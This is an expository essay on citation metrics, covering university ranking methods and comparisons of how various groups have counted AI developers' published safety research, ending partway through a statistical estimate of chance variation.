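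### Counting highly cited papers

Percentile measures are the usual remedy. PP(top 10%) is the proportion of a university's papers that are among the 10% most cited in their field and year, so the world average is 10%. Sheldrick's paper counts once, whether it has 16,000 citations or just enough to qualify. Göttingen ranked 238th on this measure, which Waltman and colleagues made the most important impact indicator in their ranking.

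The 10% cutoff is arbitrary, but moving it makes little difference to how universities compare. Their scores based on the top 5% or top 20% correlate at 0.99 with those based on the top 10%.

Ties in citation counts are a manageable problem. Williams and Bornmann (2014), in *The substantive and practical significance of citation impact differences between institutions*, imagine a field with 50 papers, of which three have 61 citations, seven have 58 and the rest have 1. The top 10% should contain five papers, but any cut-off gives either three or ten. They report that this can be solved by counting the papers tied at the cut-off fractionally. The top three count in full and each of the next seven counts as 2/7 of a paper, for a total of five.

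The larger problem is lost information. A paper just below the line is not counted, and a discovery that transforms its field counts the same as a solid paper that barely reached the top tenth.

### Papers with hundreds of authors

Anglia Ruskin University, a British university with a modest research profile, scored 99.2 and 99.4 out of 100 for citations in the 2017 and 2018 editions of the Times Higher Education ranking. Avtar Natt, a librarian at Goldsmiths, University of London, looked into the scores and found that one Anglia Ruskin researcher was an author of four Global Burden of Disease Study papers, which averaged 411 authors and 2,310 citations. By Natt's count in Scopus, those four papers accounted for 45% of the citations to the university's work from 2011 to 2015.

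Natt's data may not match Times Higher Education's exactly, and the ranking also adjusts for field, so the papers' share of the final score could be different. The cause is still clearly full counting, which gave Anglia Ruskin credit for all 9,240 citations. If the ranking had divided the credit equally among the authors, one author's share would have been about 22 citations.

Times Higher Education divided the credit only for papers with more than 1,000 authors, and gave each university on such a paper at least 5% of the credit. This affected the University of the West of England, which had six of the 2,891 authors on a paper from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. With full credit, that paper would have supplied about 13% of the university's citations. Its citation scores were 38.3 and 32.6.

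The 1,000-author threshold mostly separated physics and astronomy from medicine. Natt found 42 British papers above it with at least 100 citations, and 40 of them were in physics and astronomy. Large medical collaborations usually had only hundreds of authors, so the rule didn't affect them. This attribution rule therefore reintroduced a difference between fields into a ranking that was supposed to correct for such differences.

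Full counting has a milder version of this bias even without such extreme papers, because papers by several organisations tend to have more citations than others. Waltman and colleagues estimated that this inflates average citations by about 35% in clinical medicine, but by less than 10% in chemistry, engineering and mathematics. Nearly all the universities that gained most from full counting focused strongly on medicine.

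Fractional counting keeps the average university at 1. Suppose only two papers exist, one by university A alone that scores 0.5 and one by A and B together that scores 1.5. The average paper scores 1. With full counting, A scores 1 and B scores 1.5, so neither university is below average. With fractional counting, A gets credit for one and a half papers and scores 0.83, while B gets credit for half a paper and scores 1.5. Their average, weighted by output, is 1.

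Fractional counting would have solved the problem at Anglia Ruskin but not the one at Göttingen, where Sheldrick was the only author of his paper. It also divides credit according to the addresses on a paper, which are a poor guide to who did the work.

### How much can a score move?

Leydesdorff and Opthof (2010), in *Normalization, CWTS indicators, and the Leiden Rankings*, complained that CWTS published scores without error bars and used a rule of thumb that a difference of 0.2 from the world average was significant. They wanted statistical tests instead.

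The 2011/2012 Leiden Ranking introduced stability intervals instead. A computer draws *n* papers at random from a university's *n* papers, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this 1,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Most of the top 50 universities had narrow intervals for MNCS, but Göttingen's ran from 1.06 to 3.95 because some draws leave out the SHELX paper and others include it several times. Each copy adds about 0.95 to the score, so the top of the interval is roughly what Göttingen would score with three copies.

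These intervals help identify scores that depend on a few papers, but they don't show how much a score depends on the method. Lille 2 University of Health and Law, in France, had 15.6% of its papers in the top 10% with full counting and English-language papers only. Fractional counting lowered that to 9.9%, and including papers in other languages lowered it to 6.9%. These two choices, which had nothing to do with the quality of its research, moved Lille 2 from well above the world average to well below it. Most universities' scores changed much less.

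A large gap in rank can also reflect a small difference in score. The universities in 1st and 10th place differed by almost 0.5 in MNCS, but those in 200th and 300th differed by less than 0.1. Williams and Bornmann recommend asking whether a difference is large enough to matter in practice, as well as whether it could be due to chance.

### Where does a field end?

Every measure so far needs a list of fields, and Leydesdorff and Opthof thought this was the biggest remaining problem. CWTS used the subject categories in Web of Science. In *Remaining problems with the "New Crown Indicator" (MNCS) of the CWTS* (2010), Leydesdorff and Opthof object that the database's makers designed these categories to help people find articles, and that the categories apply to whole journals. *Circulation*, for example, is in three categories (heart research, blood research and peripheral vascular disease),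 while the *American Journal of Cardiology* is only in the first. Two similar papers on the heart can therefore have different expected citations because they appeared in different journals.

The Leiden group knew of no convincing evidence of large-scale errors in the categories, but agreed that the boundaries between disciplines are fuzzy and that no classification will be completely satisfactory.

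The composition effect returns on a smaller scale when a category combines specialties with different citation rates. Suppose a mathematics category contains equal numbers of papers from two specialties, which average 1 and 3 citations, so the expected figure for every paper is 2. A department that is average in the first specialty then scores 0.5, while one that is average in the second scores 1.5. Real categories may well contain similar differences, given how much Italian researchers' output varied between disciplines within medicine or engineering.

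Defining fields more narrowly would reduce these gaps, but the fewer papers a field contains, the more its average depends on the papers being evaluated. A group that wrote most of the papers in a specialty would score close to 1 however good or bad its work was.

Leydesdorff and Opthof preferred to weight each citation by the length of the citing paper's reference list instead of using a classification, as Leydesdorff and Shin did for South Korean universities. When Leydesdorff and Opthof tried this on seven of the Amsterdam researchers, the resulting order did not correlate statistically significantly with the order from CPP/FCSm. Seven people are too few to show which method is better. The weighting also corrects only for differences in citing habits, and Leydesdorff and Opthof acknowledged that no citation indicator can capture differences in how much people publish.

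Eight years later, Leydesdorff and Opthof (2018), in *Revisiting Relative Indicators and Provisional Truths*, noted that evaluators had increasingly abandoned the older ratio. They still faulted MNCS for using the mean on data as skewed as citations, a problem the Leiden Ranking had dealt with by moving to percentiles, and for relying on journal-based categories.

### Japan and the limits of percentiles

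The usual percentile measures make Japan look like a scientifically developing country. *Rank analysis of most cited publications, a new approach for research assessments* (2023) calls this a flagrant contradiction, because Japan had by then won 17 Nobel Prizes since 2000.

Rodríguez-Navarro (2025), in *Uncertain research country rankings*, attributes misleading rankings to the shape of countries' citation distributions. PP(top 10%) is a good guide to a country's rarest and most important papers only if the country's citations follow the same general pattern as the world's. Technologically advanced countries such as Japan publish an unusually large number of papers with few citations. These papers lower the ratio by enlarging its denominator, however many breakthroughs the country produces. Research-intensive universities have unusually few such papers, so the ratio overstates their performance.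 He concludes that evaluators should stop using the ratios for the top 10% and top 1%.

An earlier related paper, *Common bibliometric approaches fail to assess correctly the number of important scientific advances* (2022), attributes the problem to mixing research groups that differ in their aims and efficiency. Percentile measures predict rare papers well only when the groups are alike in these respects. In that case, the share of papers in the world's top 1% should be roughly the square of the share in the top 10%. By the same pattern, the share in the top 0.1% should be roughly the cube of the top 10% share.

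An invented example shows how far a mixture can depart from this. A country publishes 10,000 papers in one field. Frontier groups write 1,000 of them, and 25% of these are in the top 10%. Groups doing routine work write the other 9,000, and 3% of these are in the top 10%. The country's PP(top 10%) is 520 / 10,000 = 5.2%, about half the world average. From that figure, the rule predicts between one and two papers in the top 0.1%. Applying the rule to each set of groups separately gives about 16, more than the 10 that a country of this size would have if it matched the world average.

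Real data support this. *The extreme upper tail of Japan's citation distribution reveals its research success* (2022) compares countries' shares of top 1% and top 10% papers. Japan and South Korea were the exceptions, with more papers in the top 1% than the square rule predicts from their top 10%. In astronomy, Japan's field-normalised citation score was mostly below the world average in the early 2000s. But according to *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Scholarly Impact of Early Subaru Telescope-based Publications* (2025), Japanese papers based on the country's Subaru Telescope scored consistently higher, and in 2007 they scored more than twice the world average. These Subaru papers made up less than a tenth of Japan's astronomy papers each year.

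The Nobel Prizes are weaker evidence than they look, because Japan's recent papers could be worse than the work that won the prizes. Waltman and colleagues criticise the Shanghai ranking for using Nobel Prizes, which reflect past performance. But the argument about mixtures doesn't depend on the prizes, and it seems correct.

PP(top 10%) is a reasonable measure of the typical standard of a country's papers, and Japan's low score is informative for that purpose. Someone looking for breakthroughs needs to examine the most cited papers directly. *Improving disruptive research in the EU* (2026) does this for graphene and finds that American papers reach further into the extreme upper tail than European ones. But the extreme tail contains very few papers, so relying on it makes a ranking unstable again, as it was when Göttingen came second. PP(top 10%) avoids this problem by ignoring how far above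 the threshold a paper is, but for the same reason it is uninformative about Japan's best work.

### One score for a whole university

Normalisation does not entirely remove the incentive to close the mathematics department. Suppose that a university's 100 genetics papers average 1.5 times the world figure for their field and its 100 mathematics papers average 1.2 times the figure for theirs. Its MNCS is 1.35, and closing mathematics would raise it to 1.5. The score would rise because the mathematics papers are less far above their field's average than the genetics papers are, and no longer because mathematics has a low citation rate.

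Abramo and D'Angelo (2016), in *A farewell to the MNCS and like size-independent indicators*, reject every measure that divides by the number of papers, including PP(top 10%). They take performance to mean how much a university achieves with its staff and money. With the mathematicians gone, the sum of the normalised scores would at least fall, from 270 to 150. But a sum favours large universities, and correcting for that requires staff data, which Italy has and most international rankings lack.

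An overall score also assumes that twice the average number of citations in one field is worth as much as twice the average in any other. The Leiden group admits that this assumption may not suit fields where a paper takes far more time or money to produce.

Leydesdorff's objection therefore still applies in a narrower form. Normalisation makes citation rates for genetics and mathematics roughly comparable, but a university's normalised score still depends on which specialties and kinds of work the analyst groups together.

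Reporting separate figures for each field, as Moed suggests, deals with much of this. But it doesn't produce the overall winner that newspapers and university managers want. Each figure is also based on fewer papers, so a single paper like Sheldrick's has even more influence on an average.

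## Who has counted AI developers' safety papers, and what order do the counts give?

At least six groups have counted AI developers' safety research, and they disagree about who comes first. Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's count. Google DeepMind has the most papers in two others, but in one of those, Anthropic and OpenAI rank above it by citations. Much of the disagreement comes from where the groups looked for papers and how they credited joint work.

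### The Future of Life Institute's count

The Future of Life Institute published its figures in July 2026 as one indicator in its safety index. They cover work from January 2023 through May 2026.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
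| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic leads overall because of its 2025 papers. Excluding that year, Google DeepMind has 31 papers, Anthropic 26 and OpenAI 19. Google DeepMind had nearly twice as many as Anthropic in 2023, and OpenAI led by one paper in 2024. The yearly counts are small enough that two or three borderline decisions about what counts as safety research could change the order for a year, but changing the overall leader would take more.

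At least two sets of people made those decisions, since Zach Stein-Perlman's original list stops in July 2025 and the institute's staff compiled the rest. The compilers changed partway through 2025, the year that determines the order.

Stein-Perlman based his list partly on an earlier one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, but he was more selective and focused on extreme risks. He also mostly ignored papers developers wrote with outside researchers, and admitted he had no principled policy on them.

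The four companies with a zero may still do safety work. The compilers found nothing from them that qualified. The count excluded model cards, so dangerous-capability tests that a developer reports only in a model card don't count. Elsewhere in the index, the institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products.

### Joint papers

Google DeepMind does much better in a larger count that includes joint papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

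The researchers then searched the safety papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to a name on the list, so most safety research at these conferences comes from people with no such link.

Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Counting papers this way is equivalent to full counting in the university rankings.

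The researchers also chose one lead organisation for each paper. A company qualified only if its own authors had led the work, so a university-led paper with a single Google DeepMind co-author did not count for Google DeepMind. By this rule Google DeepMind had 42 papers, behind MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, with 48, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, with 46. Other organisations had led about three-fifths of the papers with a Google DeepMind author.

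That comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies. The researchers deliberately applied a laxer rule to other organisations, so some papers that Mila members had only co-written or mentored counted as Mila's, and MATS could be the lead organisation on a paper that mentioned it only in the acknowledgements.

Google DeepMind's lead over the other developers in the count by any affiliation is more secure. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but they would have to have missed nearly a third of OpenAI's papers and none of Google DeepMind's for the two to be level. Anthropic's founding in 2021 explains little of its deficit of 56 papers, because the conferences accepted 35 safety papers from all organisations in 2019 and 2020 combined.

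Two earlier counts credited joint papers differently. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, IAPS counted a paper if it was published on the website of one of the three companies studied, or if its first author listed one of those companies as an affiliation. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used fractional counting, which divided each paper and its citations among institutions according to how many of the authors worked at each.

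Suppose a university student is the first author of a safety paper written with two mentors at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. Each company gets credit for a whole paper if any affiliation counts, but neither gets credit if only the lead organisation counts. Fractional counting gives Google DeepMind half a paper and Anthropic a quarter. Under the IAPS rule, neither company gets credit unless it puts the paper on its own website.

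How much these rules matter depends on how often developers write papers with outsiders, and the evidence is mixed. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, describes the leading developers as "surprisingly insular". Strauss and colleagues also found little co-authorship between universities and the companies they studied. But the conference figures suggest Google DeepMind's staff often contribute to papers led by others, perhaps as mentors.

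A developer's name can affect whether a paper gets onto a list. One reader of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of safety papers, noticed that it included the paper AugMix but left out another with the same first author from the same year. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the database's list for 2019. The main difference the reader could see was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind.

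### Where developers publish

Some scholarly databases include little of Anthropic's research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks companies' AI research, lists only nine AI articles by the company between 2014 and 2024 on its page *Anthropic*, four of them on safety. The Future of Life Institute found 18 pieces of safety research by Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 alone.

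OpenAlex, which the Leiden Ranking will rely on from 2027, was even worse for this purpose, as Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in it. To fill the gap, they collected research, including blog posts, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and used the papers that IAPS had already gathered. They did not do this for Meta, and warn that they have probably underestimated the companies' impact as a result.

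Conference papers are easier to collect consistently because every developer's papers must satisfy the same reviewers. But the researchers who counted conference papers acknowledge that developers do not submit everything to conferences. They found only nine papers on AI control (keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned) and five on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them).

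Counts of what developers put on their own websites include more of this work, but developers use their websites differently. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page, which starts in 2023. The author used a language model to classify each item, from its title, as about safety or not, and then estimated how the safety share of each developer's output had changed over time.

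Anthropic's share had fallen markedly, OpenAI's had risen, and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. The author suggested that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally. The author also warned that a paper on an index is not equal to a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seemed to have a higher standard for its posts than Anthropic did.

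The count covered Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment blog, where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. After publication, a reader gave 15 examples of missing posts, including one on detecting when models lie and another on a joint safety evaluation with OpenAI. The author agreed that a second version should include the blog.

These omissions make Anthropic's safety share too low, and they could account for some of the apparent decline if Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to the alignment blog over time. In the Future of Life Institute's figures, Anthropic's yearly total of safety papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025. The share could still have fallen if the company's other publications grew faster.

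The IAPS count had a similar problem with Google DeepMind. IAPS looked for papers on the companies' websites and on arXiv, where it searched for titles containing certain keywords. An earlier version of the report omitted some relevant papers because of a coding error, which IAPS corrected in September 2024.

The corrected version was still incomplete. Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *IAPS*, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind replied that about half of his company's interpretability research was missing. He listed three papers that clearly belonged, two that would qualify under a broader definition, and two blog posts that he thought were comparable to Anthropic posts on the IAPS list.

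Oscar Delaney, one of the IAPS compilers, explained that neither search had found the missing papers, and that adding them by hand for one company would be inconsistent. The Anthropic posts counted because Anthropic called them papers on its website. Delaney preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper, even if Google DeepMind had a stricter standard.

That was a defensible way to avoid favouring any company, but it gives a higher count to a company that calls more of its work papers. It could also have affected the result. IAPS says that Anthropic wrote 12 of 17 interpretability papers, which leaves five for Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. Conmy's seven additions would raise their combined total to 12, equal to Anthropic's. The comparison is rough, because IAPS gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 elsewhere in the same report, and a similar check by somebody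 at Anthropic might have found more of its papers too.

IAPS also sorted its 80 papers by research approach. The largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training, followed by 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness (making models behave acceptably on unusual inputs) and 9 on safety evaluations. The remaining 11 covered five other approaches, with at most three papers each.

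### Citations

Only a few of the counts include citations. Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project collected 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) contributed to 383 of them, and six American universities to 795. Strauss and colleagues defined the field much more broadly than the Future of Life Institute did, and included work on bias and on the effects of AI products already in use.

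Google DeepMind ranked above every university by number of papers, adjusted for authorship, while the other companies did not stand out. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked above Google DeepMind by total citations, and all three were far ahead of Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the other universities.

The companies' figures for all generative AI research differ in the same way. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 969 papers, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. But OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each and Anthropic's 131, compared with 72 for Google DeepMind. These higher averages partly reflect how selective OpenAI and Anthropic are about what they publish, so they are weak evidence that the two companies' researchers do better work.

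A single missing paper also has a large effect on the safety citation counts. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. Strauss and colleagues report that it had 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, but their data included only an earlier version with no recorded citations.

Those 13,000 citations are more than the 8,127 that Strauss and colleagues found for all of Anthropic's generative AI research. If they had included the paper in their safety total, OpenAI would have been clearly first. Göttingen's rank also depended on whether one outlier paper was counted, but in that case it was included.

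Anthropic's position in ETO's company rankings also depends heavily on the measure. It ranks 262nd by number of AI articles but 50th by citations per article, with an average of 60.78. Its four safety articles average 77.8 citations, a figure that could change a good deal if ETO's database added one more article.

ETO has also counted safety research worldwide, using what it calls a very broad definition. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford produced the most, but Carnegie Mellon was first when ETO counted only the most cited 10% of articles from each year. ETO counted Google as a whole company, so Google's position does not show how Google DeepMind compares with OpenAI or Anthropic.

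### Comparing the results

| Count | Period | What it covers | Attribution rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | January 2023–May 2026 | Research relevant to extreme risks, mostly papers | Joint papers with outsiders mostly ignored in the original list | Anthropic 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba Cloud 4, four others 0 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Any affiliation | Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74, Anthropic 51 |
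| Same study | 2019–2026 | Same papers | Lead organisation | MATS 48, Mila 46, Google DeepMind 42 |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | 2016–2025, with later starts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Two company blogs and Google DeepMind's publications page | Company that hosts the item | Safety share falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind |
| ETO, company page | 2014–2024 | AI articles in ETO's database | Articles by the company's researchers | Anthropic 9, including 4 on safety |
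| ETO, worldwide count | 2018–2023 | Safety-related articles, very broadly defined | Authors' organisations | Google first by articles, Carnegie Mellon first by highly cited articles |
| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | January 2022–July 2024 | Papers on safe AI development from three companies | First author or company website | 80 papers; Anthropic wrote 12 of 17 on interpretability |
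| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | Safety and reliability papers on generative AI | Divided among authors | Google DeepMind first by papers; Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of it by citations |

Of the three leading developers, Anthropic comes first in the top row and last in the second, while Google DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI in both. Anthropic's totals are similar, at 46 and 51 papers, but Google DeepMind has 40 and 107, and OpenAI has 28 and 74. The conference count goes back four years further, but the conferences accepted only 114 safety papers from all organisations in those four years, so the longer period probably explains only part of the difference.

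The treatment of joint papers probably explains more. Stein-Perlman mostly ignored them, while the conference researchers counted every paper with at least one author from a developer. The Future of Life Institute also defines safety research more narrowly, but it accepts work that never appeared at a conference, which probably helps Anthropic. The totals don't show how much each choice contributes.

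The counts are also not fully independent, because Stein-Perlman drew on the IAPS list, as did Strauss and colleagues. A paper that IAPS missed was therefore somewhat more likely to be missing from their counts too. Agreement between two of these counts is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate searches would be.

Few of the people who made these counts were trying to rank developers. The Future of Life Institute was, since a panel of experts uses its figures when grading the companies. The January 2026 count was meant to test whether developers' publications matched their reputations for safety, but its author called the institute's index "a much better version" of the same exercise.

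IAPS wanted to help governments and philanthropists find research that companies were neglecting. Strauss and colleagues were mainly looking for gaps in research on AI products in everyday use. The conference researchers wanted an overview of safety research to help people set priorities. They say their results should be read as showing how safety fits into AI research, not as a study of the whole safety field. ETO's company rankings cover AI research in general, with safety as one subfield among several.

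Stein-Perlman did want to compare developers, and saw the IAPS count as a first step towards measuring the value of their safety research. He called counting papers "crude" because it doesn't measure their quality and can miss useful work that never becomes a paper. He planned to have safety researchers score each paper in his own list, but gave up because he expected scorers to be hard to find.

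## Do differences in what developers study distort the counts?

A count of safety papers combines work on very different topics, much as a university's citation total combines mathematics and genetics. Leydesdorff's objection could therefore apply to AI developers too, but the mixture distorts a ranking only if developers divide their work differently among topics and some topics yield more papers or citations for the same amount of work.

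### Topics within safety research

Safety research is a mixture of topics. The count of papers at three machine-learning conferences includes 657 on interpretability, 457 on alignment training (training models to behave as people intend) and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but only nine on control and five on model organisms. *Whose Safety?* similarly counts 761 papers on interpretability, three on model organisms and two on control at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. The two studies share many papers and both used DeepSeek's language models to sort them, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

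These figures do not prove that the counts are distorted. Control may have few papers because few people work on it, and those people may each publish as much as interpretability researchers do. A developer that is strong in control scores too low only if its work tends not to become conference papers. That is plausible, since developers do not submit everything to conferences. *Whose Safety?* also excludes workshops and conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a team that builds tests for dangerous capabilities might well publish. It includes only 11 papers on such tests.

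Suppose two developers each employ 30 safety researchers, and over a few years each interpretability researcher publishes two papers and each control researcher publishes one. The first developer has 21 people in interpretability and 9 in control, and the second has the reverse. The first publishes 51 papers and the second 39, although everyone publishes at the normal rate for their topic. If no control paper reached a conference, a count of conference papers alone would be 42 for the first developer and 18 for the second.

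The rates in this example are invented. None of the published counts gives papers per researcher for each topic, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

Developers seem to specialise. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found that Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers it covered, and suggests that this may reflect the company's values and history more than commercial incentives. Interpretability is also the largest topic in the conference count, so Anthropic should have done well there if topic mix drove the count, but it had 51 papers to Google DeepMind's 107.

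Anthropic's mix of topics may have changed since those 17 papers, which date from 2022 to mid-2024. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website. University mathematicians mostly follow the publishing habits of their field wherever they work, but AI developers' habits differ even within one topic. Comparing each paper with the average for its topic would not correct for those differences.

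Such a correction would also need averages for each year, because the field has changed quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 18% to 1%. The 2020 figures are based on only 34 papers in total.

### Citations by topic

The counts contain no direct evidence that citation rates differ between safety topics such as interpretability and control. The closest evidence is a table by Strauss and colleagues that sorts generative AI papers by keyword. University papers that mention finance average about 48 citations, and those on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, average about 10. But these averages come from the equivalent of 36 finance papers and 28 accuracy papers, and only 18% of the finance papers are safety research.

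Strauss and colleagues also checked whether topic could explain why companies' papers have more citations than universities' papers. They sorted safety papers into eight categories and controlled for category in a regression. A company paper still had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with at most 1–2% for a university paper. The mix of topics therefore doesn't seem to explain the companies' lead, at least with categories this broad. The regression treats the five companies as one group, so it can't show whether topic affects how they rank against each other.

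Even a proper table of citation rates by topic could mislead. The OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations that was missing from this dataset is about training models with human feedback. Including it would raise OpenAI's average across its generative AI papers from 278 citations to more than 470, and would probably also largely determine any average for alignment training.

### What else a developer publishes

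The January 2026 count of blog posts and papers compared developers by the share that was about safety. One reader objected that Google DeepMind publishes far more science unrelated to its Gemini models than the other developers do. The reader argued that developers keep most of their work on improving language models to themselves but can publish scientific results without helping competitors. Google DeepMind's science papers therefore lower its safety share without showing that it does less safety work.

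Suppose two developers each publish 20 safety papers and 20 papers on language models, and the second also publishes 160 on biology and physics. Safety makes up 50% of the first developer's papers and 10% of the second's. If the second developer closed its science division, its safety share would rise to 50% without any additional safety papers.

The count's author thought Google DeepMind's share best reflected how its researchers spend their time, because it came from an index of papers while the other two shares came from company blogs. The author and the reader may both be right, since Google DeepMind could devote a small share of all its research to safety but a much larger share of its language-model research. The reader cared about the language-model share and doubted that it could be worked out from public data.

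Anthropic's falling share has a similar weakness. The author suggested that the company's safety work might have kept pace while the people building its products, such as the coding tool Claude Code, had more to announce.

This is a strong objection to ranking developers by the share of their papers that are about safety, but it does not affect the number of safety papers. The Future of Life Institute counts 40 from Google DeepMind, and that total would be the same however many biology papers the company published.

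### Which work counts as safety

Researchers disagree widely about what safety research is. *Whose Safety?* compares its labels with those of an earlier study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, it classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so the disagreement is mostly about safety.

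Many of the decisions about what counts as safety depend on small distinctions. *Whose Safety?* classifies research on fooling a language model as safety, but research on fooling an image classifier as reliability. It puts methods for training models without exposing private data under ethics, but attacks that extract such data from a language model under safety.

How a wider definition would change the picture depends on what it adds:

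- **Fairness.** *Whose Safety?* found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, so including ethics would nearly triple the field. Universities would probably gain most. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias was far more prominent in universities' citations than in companies'.
- **Hallucination.** The Future of Life Institute excludes it, but companies are relatively active here. Strauss and colleagues credit them with the equivalent of 24 papers on accuracy and universities with 28, although the universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers overall.
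- **Privacy and security.** This would probably help Google DeepMind, whose work in the area stands out in the paper counts of Strauss and colleagues.

Google DeepMind leads that broad count and Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's narrow one, but the counts also use different rules for joint papers. Applying both definitions to the same papers under the same attribution rule would isolate the effect of the definition.

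The boundary between safety and capability research is no clearer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* acknowledges that some work belongs to both. Researchers first developed training with human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell. Treating work on better human feedback as product development would remove 31 of the 80 papers in that count. Strauss and colleagues think alignment research of this kind helped make Anthropic and OpenAI prominent, so those two would probably lose the most citations.

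Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers from AI safety with 1,775 from AI ethics. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to prevent misuse and how to teach models human values, yet about 95% of the papers hardly engage with the other field's concerns. Whether a paper on one of these problems is counted as safety research may therefore depend partly on its authors' field.

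Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled their safety papers from an existing collection and from the work of 35 chosen laboratories and researchers. This was a sensible way to map the field, but a ranking of developers based on such a list would favour those already known for safety.

The choice of definition also depends on which harms matter most. *Whose Safety?* objects that the narrow definition leaves racial harm to other fields, and no abstract among its 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities. Readers worried mainly about discrimination could reasonably want a different ranking from those worried mainly about losing control of AI.

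### Value, size and credit

Stein-Perlman attached several warnings to his list of developers' safety research that would apply even if everyone agreed on how to define safety research. One was that some papers are much more valuable than others. A count gives a small extension of a known method the same weight as a discovery that changes how every developer trains its models.

He also thought that a smaller company should get more credit for publishing the same amount, but he found size too hard to measure. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to count all employees or only safety researchers. Suppose developer A publishes 40 safety papers and has 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety research, while developer B publishes 30 and has 3,000 employees, 30 of them in safety research. A publishes 0.8 papers per safety researcher and B publishes 1.0, so B's researchers are more productive.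 But A publishes 40 papers per thousand employees and B only 10, which suggests A gives safety a higher priority.

AI developers have nothing like Italy's register of academics by discipline, and many of their employees do both safety work and product work.

Stein-Perlman's last warning is about credit, most of which he believed belongs to the researchers. A company helps by paying them and giving them access to powerful models, and does harm when it makes them publish less. He concluded that a company's output mostly shows whether good researchers want to work there, rather than how virtuous the company is.

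This seems right about praise, but it goes too far if the aim is to see where safety research gets done. A company that attracts good safety researchers and pays for their work has done something useful, whatever its motives. The count also misses the help companies give outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute found no qualifying papers from DeepSeek, but notes that DeepSeek releases its models' weights and some intermediate versions from training, which others can study. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research run by the British government's AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute records such support under a separate indicator.

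### How much could be chance?

The leading totals in the Future of Life Institute's count (46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind and 28 for OpenAI) are small, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much they might vary by luck. Suppose that each developer's papers appear independently of one another at a steady average rate. The number in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum:

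Anthropic and Google DeepMind: difference 6, standard error √(46 + 40) ≈ 9.3

Anthropic and OpenAI: difference 18, standard error √(46 + 28) ≈ 8.6

Google DeepMind and OpenAI: difference 12, standard error √(40 + 28) ≈ 8.2.

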